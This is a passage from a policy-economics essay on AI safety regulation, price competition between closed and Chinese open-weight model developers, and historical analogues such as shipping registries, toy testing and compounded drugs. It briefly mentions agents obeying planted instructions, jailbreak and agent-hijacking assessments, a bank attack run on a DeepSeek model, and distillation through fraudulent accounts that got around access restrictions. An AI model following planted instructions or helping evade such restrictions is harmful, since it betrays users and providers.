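A trustworthy certificate would remove the startup's doubt. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines how certificates can fail. In its model, a seller chooses how open to be to auditors and separately chooses how much to spend on preventing harm. The buyer sets a minimum level of openness and, after buying, decides how closely to monitor the product. Monitoring is worth less if switching to another seller would be expensive. Regulators can penalize the seller only when someone has evidence.

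Under these rules, the seller meets only the minimum requirements and prevents only as much harm as the risk of getting caught makes worthwhile. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, because meeting the visible requirement replaces the safety it was meant to produce.

The worked example starts with a 60 percent chance of harm if the seller does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the seller's efforts reduce that chance only to 37 percent. Easier switching lowers it to 27 percent, and adding strong independent audits eliminates it. The percentages come from assumed values, but the comparison suggests that a certificate is worth much more when the auditor can gather evidence without the seller's help.

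This could favor open-weight models, since any auditor can download Kimi and test it without asking Moonshot. But it may be hard to find someone to pay for the audit, because if one host paid, every other host could advertise the same result for the same weights without sharing the cost. Certificates also go out of date when buyers alter a model, as Airbnb did with Qwen.

Governments can avoid the first problem by paying for tests and publishing the results. In a 2026 report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asks the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which introduces a Chinese translation of the report. The assessment would cover jailbreaks and agent hijacking. A three-day assessment would probably miss a flaw like Qwen3-Coder's.

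Insurance could make the difference in failure rates show up in the price. At $1,000 per failure, an insurer that knew the true rates would charge at least $5 per task for the audited provider and $20 for the unvetted one. The startup could then compare total prices of $15 and $22 without testing either model. But the insurer would need to know more than the startup does, which requires audits or a long record of claims. Models change every few months, so such a record would soon be out of date.

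Good information helps buyers less once they have chosen a provider, because switching can be slow. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model it had built into a larger system could take six months. If a test revealed a serious flaw in that model, DoorDash might have to keep using it for that long.

### Does competition reward safety?

Two economic models give different answers, largely because they use different definitions of safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, defines it as preventing accidents that cost the buyer money. In this model, one supplier sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency bears the cost.

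The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add training of their own before they compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the supplier's safety investment and k is the agency's. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, and b measures how expensive accidents are. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the supplier's general training carries over to the agency's work, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents.

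A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its competitors. The agency gains from that, but the industry as a whole does not, so agencies spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. In Tsoy's formulas, a cost reduction is worth more to the agency than to the industry by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their services are. With five agencies and γ at 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. If β is 1, each agency then aims for about 1.9 times as much safety training as would suit the industry.

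Competition also shrinks each agency's sales, so each has less to gain from improving safety. With the same γ, going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's training target by about a fifth. More competitors can therefore mean less safety, even while every agency spends more than the industry would like.

The supplier tends to invest too little because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription, the supplier has half the bargaining power, and ρ is also one half. As long as the agencies still add their own training, the supplier invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone.

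An appendix covers the case where the agencies could use an open-weight model instead. The option gives them more bargaining power, which lowers the supplier's fee, but the supplier invests the same amount in safety unless it leaves the market. An agency that switches generally ends up with less safety training in total, because it loses the supplier's contribution.

In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) assume instead that safety makes a model less useful. An established company and a newcomer each train a model, dividing their data between safety and performance. The established company must meet a stricter safety standard because regulators and the public watch it more closely. Users choose whichever model performs better.

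In this model, the newcomer needs only a limited amount of data to catch up, even if the established company has an unlimited amount, because the safety standard caps the established company's performance. When both have limited data, the newcomer at first needs about as much as the established company. Later, as the established company's data grows, doubling that data raises the newcomer's requirement by only about 68 percent, based on an estimate of how language models improve with data. Eventually the requirement stops growing.

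The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as the two safety standards converge. Each time the resulting difference in performance halves, the newcomer needs nearly eight times as much data, or about fifteen times as much once the standards are close. Identical standards would remove the advantage, so established developers have a reason to want them. Jagadeesan and colleagues see a dilemma for regulators, because lighter rules for newcomers bring more competition but also "a race to the bottom for safety".

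Each assumption fits some kinds of safety work. Training that stops an agent from obeying planted instructions makes the product better for the startup, so Tsoy's model applies. But Hugging Face needed help that the safeguards blocked, which is the conflict Jagadeesan and colleagues describe. A compliant developer may be able to charge for protection against planted instructions, but it loses customers when its safeguards block help they need.

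### When other people bear the harm

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, where most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the model. If using the unvetted provider adds a one-in-a-billion chance per task of a $10 billion disaster, the expected harm is $10 per task, more than the $8 the startup saves. But a startup with $5 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most half a cent per task.

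An attack on South Korean banks in the fall of 2026 shows how an AI model can harm people other than its user. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Choosing a different provider for their own work would not have protected the banks, because the attacker chose the model.

Competition between developers may add to this kind of risk. In a June 2026 working paper, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modeled firms racing to build advanced AI and found that competition may lead them to put speed ahead of safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A developer that spends money to prevent a catastrophe can't expect the startup to repay it. If that spending is the main difference between two providers, buyers have a strong reason to treat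 them as interchangeable and choose the cheaper one.

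## What changes when the higher-priced group consists of companies?

Some buyers already give Kimi or DeepSeek routine work that once went to Claude, so closed developers could lose customers. Bonacich's theory starts from that kind of threat, but she wrote about people selling their own labor, who may go hungry if they accept lower wages. A company can cut its prices without that risk, sell a cheap product alongside an expensive one, and pay lobbyists to shape the rules it will have to follow.

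The parts of her theory have fairly clear counterparts in AI:

| In Bonacich's theory | In AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-priced workers | Compliant developers, such as Anthropic | A developer can also sell a cheap model or publish its weights |
| Cheaper workers | Unvetted providers, such as Moonshot by American standards | A provider can pass an audit and join the other group |
| Employers | Business customers and hosts | Hosts resell the work, and some make models themselves |
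| The state | Legislatures and regulators | Their rules create part of the cost gap |

Of the groups in Bonacich's theory, employers have the weakest match in the AI market. A startup that buys AI services gains when prices fall, as employers in the theory gain from cheaper labor. A company that hosts AI models is more like a labor contractor, because it earns money on whichever model the customer picks and loses business if a government bans a popular one. Amazon hosts DeepSeek's models, publishes its own open-weight model and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Predicting Amazon's lobbying from the table would also require knowing how much it earns from each of these.

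### What a company can do that a worker could not

In Bonacich's account, some workers cost more because they have savings, rights and unions, and they keep the extra pay. A safety rule also raises a developer's costs, but the developer pays that money to testers and auditors. A developer that asks for such a rule therefore gains only if the rule costs competitors even more, wins customers' trust or prevents a harm the developer cares about. All three can be true at once, and outsiders can rarely tell which mattered most to the developer.

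A cheaper AI provider can also change groups, whereas a Chinese cigar maker in San Francisco could not become white. Moonshot could submit Kimi to an American audit. If Kimi passed, it would probably stay cheap, because compliance costs explain so little of the price gap. Anthropic would then face the same competitor, now certified, at nearly the same price.

The design of the audit therefore matters. South Africa's certification board was formally open to all miners, but not in practice. A cheaper provider has a real chance if the standard is published, any provider can attempt it, and the auditor has no stake in the result. Whatever it is called, a rule based on the developer's nationality does not offer that chance.

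Removing an unvetted provider is harder than deporting workers, as Australia did with Pacific Islanders, because no government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A government could still order hosts to drop Kimi or ban it from its own offices, and large companies would mostly obey. A startup running Kimi on its own machines would be much harder to catch. In Bonacich's theory, a strong higher-priced group that can't remove a competitor will try to confine it to lesser work.

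Safety rules may also protect outsiders. A model with weak safeguards might help a criminal attack people who never bought anything from either provider, so restricting it could be right even if Anthropic profits. An Islander who cut sugar cane for low pay posed no such danger. The same rule can protect the public and favor large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug approval, which may make medicine safer on balance but is far easier for large companies to afford than for small innovators.

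### Theories written for firms

The economist George Stigler published a broader theory a year before Bonacich's. He argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. He thought companies usually prefer this to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would take a share of it.

One of his examples was the American railroads' fight against trucks. By the early 1930s, every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds if a truck served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and where the roads were good. These conditions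 explained about half of the variation in the limits. Heavy trucks damage poor roads, so the limits reflected both a public concern and the railroads' interest in weakening a competitor.

Bonacich's higher-priced group fears competitors who cost less, whereas Stigler's industry wants to keep out new competitors whatever they charge. Under Stigler's theory, Anthropic and OpenAI would want barriers against an expensive American newcomer as well as against Moonshot.

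Stigler also better explains who resists. A rule that costs each of a million customers a few dollars meets little opposition because none of them has much reason to fight it, but a few large buyers will organize. Among the professions he compared, about 40 percent of people in licensed professions worked for someone else, against 88 percent in unlicensed ones. He thought employers had blocked licensing where they would have had to pay for it. Veterinarians, whose main customers were livestock farmers, got licensing later in states with a lot of livestock.

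His evidence is thin in places, and he called some of his own licensing results "not robust". An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, citing the claim that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them. The narrower claim that companies seek barriers to entry when they can get them does not depend on this broader one.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can gain from a rule that makes its own product more expensive. A price war costs a large company money from the first day and pays off only if competitors leave. Raising competitors' costs can pay off immediately, because the competitors cut output or charge more, which lets the large company raise its own price. The paper's examples include a mandatory product standard, which may exclude competitors while costing the large company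 almost nothing.

They model one dominant firm and many small ones. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, their setup implies that

price rise = rise in small firms' marginal cost / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × s))

Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more request. σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises, and s measures how sharply small firms cut output when their margins shrink. The strategy is profitable if the price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost does.

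Suppose a filtering rule adds 20 cents per million tokens to small firms' costs and 5 cents to those of the dominant firm, which has 60 percent of the market. With ε at 1 and s at 2, the price rises by about 9 cents, which is more than the dominant firm's added cost, so it profits from the rule. If buyers are three times as responsive to price, the price rises by only 4 cents and the dominant firm loses. Buyers are more responsive when they can download a model that the rule doesn't cover, so a company using this strategy would want the rule to cover all providers.

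Audits work differently because their cost is mostly fixed. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. An audit fee doesn't make the next request more expensive to answer, so it gives a small developer no direct reason to raise its price. The fee helps the large developer mainly by leading a small one to quit or never start.

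Salop and Scheffman also mention a coal industry case, *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, that connects their theory to Bonacich's. An industry-wide wage agreement raised costs more for small mines than for large ones, which relied more on machinery and less on labor. The trustees of the union's welfare fund sued a small operator for unpaid royalties. In response, the operator accused the union and the large companies of, among other things, persuading the Labor Department to set a high minimum wage for firms selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. A common wage is a form of equalization, but the operator saw it as a way to drive small mines out of business.

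An AI developer that asks for the same safety tests for everyone could want its competitors either to meet the standard or to leave the market. Its position on the price of the tests may show which. It has reason to support public funding for tests or a short form for small firms if it wants competitors to meet the standard, and to oppose both if it wants them gone.

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Pennington* (1965) that companies may lobby the government together even if they mean to eliminate competition, but American antitrust law can punish them for agreeing privately to eliminate it. Developers that want to act jointly against a cheaper competitor therefore have a legal reason to lobby the government.

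While working for the federal government in the 1970s, Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations. He expected businesses to oppose expensive rules, but found that some feared losing them. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such a law because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. Regulators also like the law because it is easy to administer.

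Yandle argues that a commercial group has more success when it shares a demand with people who have no money at stake. Those people may be right, as the Baptists may be about alcohol. In Bonacich's theory, the outcome depends mainly on the higher-priced group's own power, whereas in Yandle's it depends on finding the right ally, whose concerns affect what the rule covers. If AI developers ally with officials worried about China, the rule will probably target Chinese models, including any that pass an audit. If they ally with campaigners worried about biological weapons, it will target dangerous abilities, and Anthropic's strongest models may be the first it covers.

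Such alliances can also end. Yandle listed new technology among the reasons companies turn against rules they once wanted, because rules that protect a business can come to restrict it. A closed developer that later decides to publish its weights would be in that position.

### Ships under flags of convenience

A ship generally follows the law of the country where its owner registers it. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register foreign-owned ships and let the owners hire crews from anywhere. Unions call these registries flags of convenience. Owners who use them can avoid the wages and taxes of their own countries.

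In a 2011 comparison, the US Maritime Administration put the average cost of operating an American-flagged ship at about $20,000 a day, and a foreign-flagged ship at about $7,500. Crew costs accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the difference.

The International Transport Workers' Federation, an alliance of unions, began its campaign against these flags in 1948. It wanted to bring ships back to their owners' national registries and, until that happened, to win minimum pay for the crews. It relied mainly on dockworkers, who could refuse to load a ship. In December 1958 unions in several countries boycotted ships flying these flags for four days.

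Shipowners resisted, as Bonacich would expect of employers, and the U.S. government supported the American ones. The Defense Department wanted American-owned ships under Liberian and Panamanian flags to remain available in wartime. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that American labor law did not cover foreign crews on foreign-flagged ships, which deprived the unions of one of their main strategies.

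The attempt to bring the ships home failed. Panama, Honduras and Liberia had about 5 percent of the world's merchant tonnage in 1950, and Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now have nearly half. The American-flagged oceangoing fleet shrank from more than 1,000 ships in the 1950s to fewer than 200. Many of the remaining ships depend on cargo that the law reserves for them. The Jones Act of 1920 limits cargo between American ports to ships that Americans build, own and crew. Other laws reserve military cargo and a share of other government cargo, such as food aid, for American-flagged ships, but foreign-flagged ships can compete for the rest.

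Some high-wage countries responded by lowering their own requirements. In 1987 Norway opened a second registry that let shipowners hire foreign crews at the wages of the crews' home countries, and Denmark and Germany soon opened similar registries. This helped Norwegian shipowners but not Norwegian sailors. A company can ask for lighter rules and keep the savings, whereas a worker who gives up a wage standard takes a pay cut.

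The campaign for minimum pay did better. Thousands of ships under flags of convenience now sail with agreements that the federation accepts. Shipowners and unions also negotiate a minimum wage through the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. In January 2026 that minimum rose to $690 a month for an able seafarer, which is far below American or Norwegian pay. Unions in India and other countries that supply crews had objected to higher rates, because their members were hired partly for their lower pay.

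Safety standards improved through port inspections instead. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany in 1978, European governments were under pressure to act against dangerous ships whatever their flag. In 1982, 14 maritime authorities agreed to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner fixes the faults, and the authorities publish a ranking of flags by how often their ships are detained. In recent years they have carried out roughly 17,000 inspections a year, and about 4 percent have ended in detention. The Maritime Labour Convention, in force since 2013, extended this kind of inspection to working conditions. Under the convention, ports must not treat ships from countries that haven't ratified it any better than ships from countries that have.

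Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on the inspectors' white list of good performers for years. They met the common safety standard and kept nearly all their price advantage, because it came from lower wages and taxes. Kimi could also meet a common safety standard and keep nearly all its price advantage.

Port inspection works because a ship has to dock somewhere. For AI, the nearest equivalent of a port is a large cloud host, where a government can check the host's models and filters. But a downloaded model doesn't have to pass through such a host.

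### Toy testing after the 2007 recalls

In the summer of 2007, Mattel recalled about 1.5 million Fisher-Price toys worldwide because their paint might contain too much lead. Another American company, RC2, had just recalled about as many wooden Thomas & Friends trains. Chinese factories had made both. Lead paint on toys had been illegal in the United States since 1978, so the problem was a failure to check for it.

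That September, the largest American toy makers asked the federal government to make safety testing mandatory. The New York Times called this an unusual step and linked it to a loss of public confidence. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in 2008, with a House vote of 424 to 1. The act lowered the limit for lead in paint, set new limits for lead in the other parts of children's products, and required makers to have those products tested by an approved laboratory.

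The Handmade Toy Alliance, which small makers formed in response, said laboratories were charging about $4,000 to test each toy design. At that price, a workshop selling 200 wooden cars of one design would pay $20 per car, and a company selling a million would pay less than half a cent. The German company Selecta stopped selling its wooden toys in the United States and blamed the cost of the law. Mattel got approval in 2009 to use its own laboratories, under a provision that required it to protect them from pressure from the rest of the company.

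The evidence that large toy makers wanted to raise their rivals' costs is weak, even though this looks like a textbook case of that strategy. Mattel was not losing sales to people carving cars in their garages, and those people were not cheaper. Mattel had carelessly sold dangerous toys, which made parents distrust other companies' toys as well. Large makers therefore had a good reason to want a test that would reassure customers, even if no small maker ever closed. Bonacich's theory doesn't explain their request, because the request did not start with a price gap.

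The small makers got relief, but slowly. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the act, postponed much of the testing requirement. In 2011 Congress told the commission to spare small makers some of the outside tests if they had no more than $1 million in annual revenue from consumer products and made no more than 7,500 units of the toy. They still had to meet the lead limits and get outside tests for some hazards, including lead paint.

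Stigler noticed that small firms do better in politics than their market share would suggest. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest 3.8 percent. California's $500 million threshold similarly favors small AI developers by giving them an exemption, though California included it from the start.

Toy recalls fell from 172 in fiscal 2008 to 31 in fiscal 2013. The law can't explain the whole drop, because companies had also become more careful after the scandal, but the drop is large enough to make a public benefit plausible. The law also burdened small makers, and Congress could reduce that burden without giving up the lead limits.

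### Weight-loss drugs

The fight over weight-loss drugs is the closest of these cases to AI. Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide (as Wegovy and Ozempic), and Eli Lilly sells tirzepatide (as Zepbound and Mounjaro). Both companies paid for the clinical trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires before approving a drug. Compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs themselves, sell versions with what they describe as the same active ingredients. The FDA does not review these versions for safety, effectiveness or quality before they go on sale.

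American law lets compounders copy an approved drug during a shortage. Semaglutide and tirzepatide both ran short from 2022, and telehealth companies built large businesses by prescribing the copies online. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025.

A patient in Semuels (2026), *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?*, paid $250 a month for compounded tirzepatide in 2026, when Lilly's direct sales site would have charged her $399. The $149 difference doesn't measure the cost of approval, because Lilly's price also covers research and includes whatever profit its patents allow. The gap used to be wider. Zepbound, Lilly's brand of tirzepatide, had a list price above $1,000 when Lilly began selling cheaper vials directly to patients in 2024. Competition from compounders may have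 been one reason that Lilly, the more expensive seller, opened this cheaper line.

Both manufacturers went to court, and in October 2024 Novo also asked the FDA to put semaglutide on a list of drugs too difficult for pharmacies to compound, which would have barred copies even in a shortage. The compounders had trade associations to argue for them. Pharmacy Times (2026) expected two pharmacists' groups to comment on the FDA's next move.

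That move came on April 30, 2026, when the FDA proposed to keep semaglutide, tirzepatide and an older drug, liraglutide, off the list of ingredients that "outsourcing facilities" may use. These facilities can make compounded drugs in bulk, without a prescription for each patient. FDA's *List of Bulk Drug Substances for Which There Is a Clinical Need* (2026) explains that a facility may use an unlisted ingredient only during a shortage. To get on the list, an ingredient must meet a clinical need, and the FDA doesn't count a lower price as one.

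The FDA first asks whether something about the approved drug makes it unsuitable for some patients. It weighs the safety of the compounded version only if the answer is yes. It found no such problem with the approved drugs, so it never ruled on arguments that the compounders' ingredients were unsafe. It did warn that unnecessary compounding exposes patients to drugs that haven't met its standards. In the FDA (2026) announcement, Commissioner Marty Makary gave protecting patients as one reason and the "integrity of the drug approval process" as another. Preserving that integrity also benefits the companies that paid for approval.

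The Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding stressed in *FDA moves to exclude three GLP-1s from 503B compounding* that the proposal covers only outsourcing facilities. Ordinary compounding pharmacies, which fill individual prescriptions, work under separate rules. They may not routinely make essentially a copy of an approved drug, but they can serve a patient who is allergic to one of its inactive ingredients or needs a strength the manufacturer doesn't sell. This is close to a caste arrangement, because the cheaper seller may stay in the market only for work the expensive one doesn't do.

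Sellers have looked for ways around it, much as South African mine owners did with the colour bar. Pitts (2026) complains in *The Vitamin Alibi* that some compounders add a vitamin to the drug and call the result personalized medicine. In June the FDA cited more than two dozen telehealth companies for marketing compounded versions without authorization (RAPS, *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations*). In September CBS News reported that the agency had warned a major pharmacy about making copies in "inordinate amounts" (*Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?*).

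The copies are still selling more than a year after both shortages ended. Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) found in a survey from late May and early June that 18 percent of people taking these drugs for weight loss used a compounded version and 66 percent used a brand-name one. Bilodeau (2026) notes in *Compounders maintain a firm grip on the GLP-1 market* that compounders kept their share despite numerous lawsuits by drug companies.

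Gallup also reported a shift toward the copies, because 36 percent of compounded users had switched from a brand and only 11 percent of brand users had switched the other way. But there are far more brand users. As shares of all users, the two flows are about equal:

0.36 × 18% ≈ 6.5% switched from a brand to a compounded version

0.11 × 66% ≈ 7.3% switched from a compounded version to a brand

Only about 100 people in the survey used a compounded version, so even these figures are rough. They suggest that confinement had stopped use of the copies from growing but had not ended it. More than half of those who had switched from a brand to a copy gave cost or insurance as their main reason.

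By the fall, safety problems were adding to the pressure. *GLP-1 compounder issues recall for copycat Zepbound* (Gardner, 2026) reported a recall on October 22 and growing concern about such products. On November 17, *'Selling and marketing snake oil'* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) described experts as increasingly worried about safety and effectiveness, while defenders still argued that compounding lowers prices and helps patients who need an individualized version.

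The government chose the opposite policy in another dispute over compounding. At the end of October, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, said it would not act against pharmacies that compound certain other peptides. HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) gives the lack of approved products as the reason. This reasoning is consistent, since patients without an approved drug have a stronger case for an unapproved one. But Bonacich would also predict this result, since compounders met less resistance where there was no higher-priced seller to object.

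### Five predictions for AI

These theories make testable predictions about AI. The predictions are based on conditions already established: the two kinds of provider compete for routine work, governments can't recall published weights, and some of the buyers and hosts who benefit from cheap models are large companies.

1. Developers that sell only closed models will push hardest for limits on unvetted providers, and developers that also publish weights will push less or ask for exceptions. The prediction fails if closed developers stay out of the fight or if publishing weights makes no difference. If closed developers work just as hard to keep out expensive newcomers, Stigler's theory explains their behavior better than Bonacich's.

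2. Hosts and companies that use a lot of cheap AI will lead the resistance, with startups less effective because they are small and scattered. Chip makers should join them, since cheaper models mean more demand for chips. In Stigler's comparison, butter producers want to suppress margarine but are happy to promote bread. Silence from large buyers while a ban threatens their suppliers would count against this, and so would hosts lobbying for the ban.

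3. Compliant developers will ask for common rules more often than for bans on named competitors. Common rules are easier to defend in public, attract allies who care about safety and may cost a large developer very little. Demands for a ban that no provider could escape by passing a test would contradict this. So would developers putting most of their effort into lightening their own rules, as Norwegian shipowners did. If they do ask for common rules, their attitude to cheap testing for small competitors will help to separate Bonacich's equalization from Salop and Scheffman's strategy.

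4. Where governments act against open-weight models, they will mostly confine them. They will keep unvetted models out of government offices, defense work and perhaps banks, while private companies go on using them elsewhere. A general ban that actually reduced private use would be evidence against this. So would a government that restricted private companies but let its own offices use the same models.

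5. Demands for restrictions will grow when cheaper models catch up in quality while staying cheap, and fade when closed developers cut their own prices. The relevant price is the cost of a finished task, not the list price. If demands instead jump after a cyberattack or a security scare and ignore changes in price, Yandle's moral allies matter more than the price gap. Closed developers' price cuts in the second half of 2026 make it possible to check.

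## Have compliant developers lobbied to exclude cheaper providers?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked the US government to act against Chinese competitors, but their published requests did not call for a general ban on cheap open-weight models. An anonymous source told Axios that leading labs or their allies repeatedly proposed such a ban in private. Anthropic says it never advocated one. Federal lobbying reports are weak evidence because companies must disclose what they spent and which bills they discussed, but not which side they took. The companies' letters and essays are better evidence because they contain exact requests.

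### OpenAI's request about Chinese models

In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, replied with 15 pages of proposals on March 13, less than two months after DeepSeek released R1.

In the document, Lehane asked for something narrower than a general ban on DeepSeek. He proposed sorting countries into three tiers for export controls, with American allies and other friendly countries in Tier I and China in Tier III. To protect American technology in Tier I data centers, he wrote, security requirements "could include" a ban on Chinese-made equipment and "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". It is unclear whether he meant every Chinese model or only those with such faults. Because this was part of an export plan, it probably would not have stopped an American startup from running DeepSeek in the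 United States.

Lehane also compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and warned against building on its models in critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses. He argued that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to hand over user data or manipulate its models. The data risk applies to DeepSeek's own service but not to a copy of a model running on an American company's machines, while manipulation is a risk in both cases.

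Another complaint was about the cost of compliance. Lehane wrote that state AI laws were "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies", which would give Chinese developers an advantage. Lehane asked for relief from the rules, whereas higher-priced workers with that complaint might have demanded that the cheaper group meet them too. Under the proposal, developers that joined a voluntary federal testing program would get liability protections and would no longer have to follow state rules on frontier model security. Norwegian shipowners got similar relief when their government let them hire foreign crews at foreign wages.

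A smaller proposal would have helped companies like OpenAI sell to the government. Lehane wanted a faster security approval for AI tools. His suggested criteria included US incorporation and a "first-party" model (one the seller built itself) ranked in the top 20 of a recognized evaluation. A small American host selling a downloaded copy of DeepSeek would have failed the second criterion, even with excellent security.

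### Complaints about distillation

OpenAI began complaining privately about distillation soon after R1 came out, according to Taipei Times (2026). On February 12, 2026, it sent a memo to the House committee on China accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that wants tougher action against China, summarizes OpenAI's allegations that DeepSeek's employees used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's access restrictions and relied on unauthorized resellers.

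Eleven days later, Anthropic made its own complaint in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It traced the accounts through internet addresses and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

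The largest accusation came in June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee in which Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Two days after the letter's date, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's strongest models.

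A rough calculation shows why a developer might turn to the government over this. Suppose each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of output (an invented figure) at Claude Sonnet's 2025 price of $15 per million:

28.8 million × 2,000 × $15 / 1 million = $864,000

Even if the true figure were ten times higher, Alibaba would have paid very little for training data from one of the world's best models. Anthropic would lose ordinary customers if it raised prices to stop this, and it says new accounts replace the ones it bans.

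Anthropic's stated safety concern was that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so distillation could spread dangerous abilities. But in the same post, Anthropic complained that competitors get these abilities "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them. Stopping distillation would address both concerns, so it is hard to tell from the request which mattered more to Anthropic.

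*Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, urged Congress to respond with "export controls on advanced American compute". This remedy went further than the complaint about distillation, because even a Chinese developer that had never distilled anyone's model would lose access to chips. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, pointed out that existing export controls don't cover distillation, because sending questions to a model is not exporting it.

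The closed developers largely agreed in accusing Chinese developers of distillation. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute listed Google and xAI among the accusers in written testimony to the House committee on China.

### Anthropic asks for mandatory testing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much broader request in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve before they carry passengers. He proposed that a qualified outsider test every model above a threshold of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He wanted the law to limit this power to the four risks and protect developers from political favoritism.

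Until then Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have produced useless paperwork. Anthropic therefore supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei thought Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had ended that uncertainty. Anthropic published draft legislation with the essay and promised the legislation "substantial financial backing".

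Amodei's proposal is closer to equalization than anything in OpenAI's 2025 submission, because the same test would apply to Claude and to any other model trained with as much compute. A compute threshold would be a poor way to hinder cheap competitors. Anthropic describes distillation as a way to build a strong model with much less compute, so a distilled model could escape the test while Claude had to take it. A developer that wanted only to burden Moonshot would have picked a different threshold. In July Amodei wrote of testing all "sufficiently capable" models, which would include strong distilled models.

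Amodei also wanted developers of advanced models to protect their weights from theft, which a company can't do if it publishes them. In his list of rules, he does not explain how an open-weight developer would comply. If lawmakers applied this rule to every advanced model, it would end the release of advanced open-weight models in the United States, even those that had passed the safety tests.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

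Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. It became the first Chinese model to lead Frontend Code Arena, a public ranking of coding ability, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Within days, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were again considering measures that might amount to a ban on Chinese models. Other officials had blocked several earlier attempts.

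The same article contains the most direct evidence of lobbying for exclusion. A source close to the administration said that leading AI labs or their allies had approached it every three to five months with an idea to ban open-source models. The source did not name the labs, and "allies" could mean investors or sympathetic think tanks. The claim is also secondhand, and no document or named official has confirmed it.

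OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 22, 2026). Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that an OpenAI executive predicted a "dystopian hellscape" if Chinese open-source technology became dominant.

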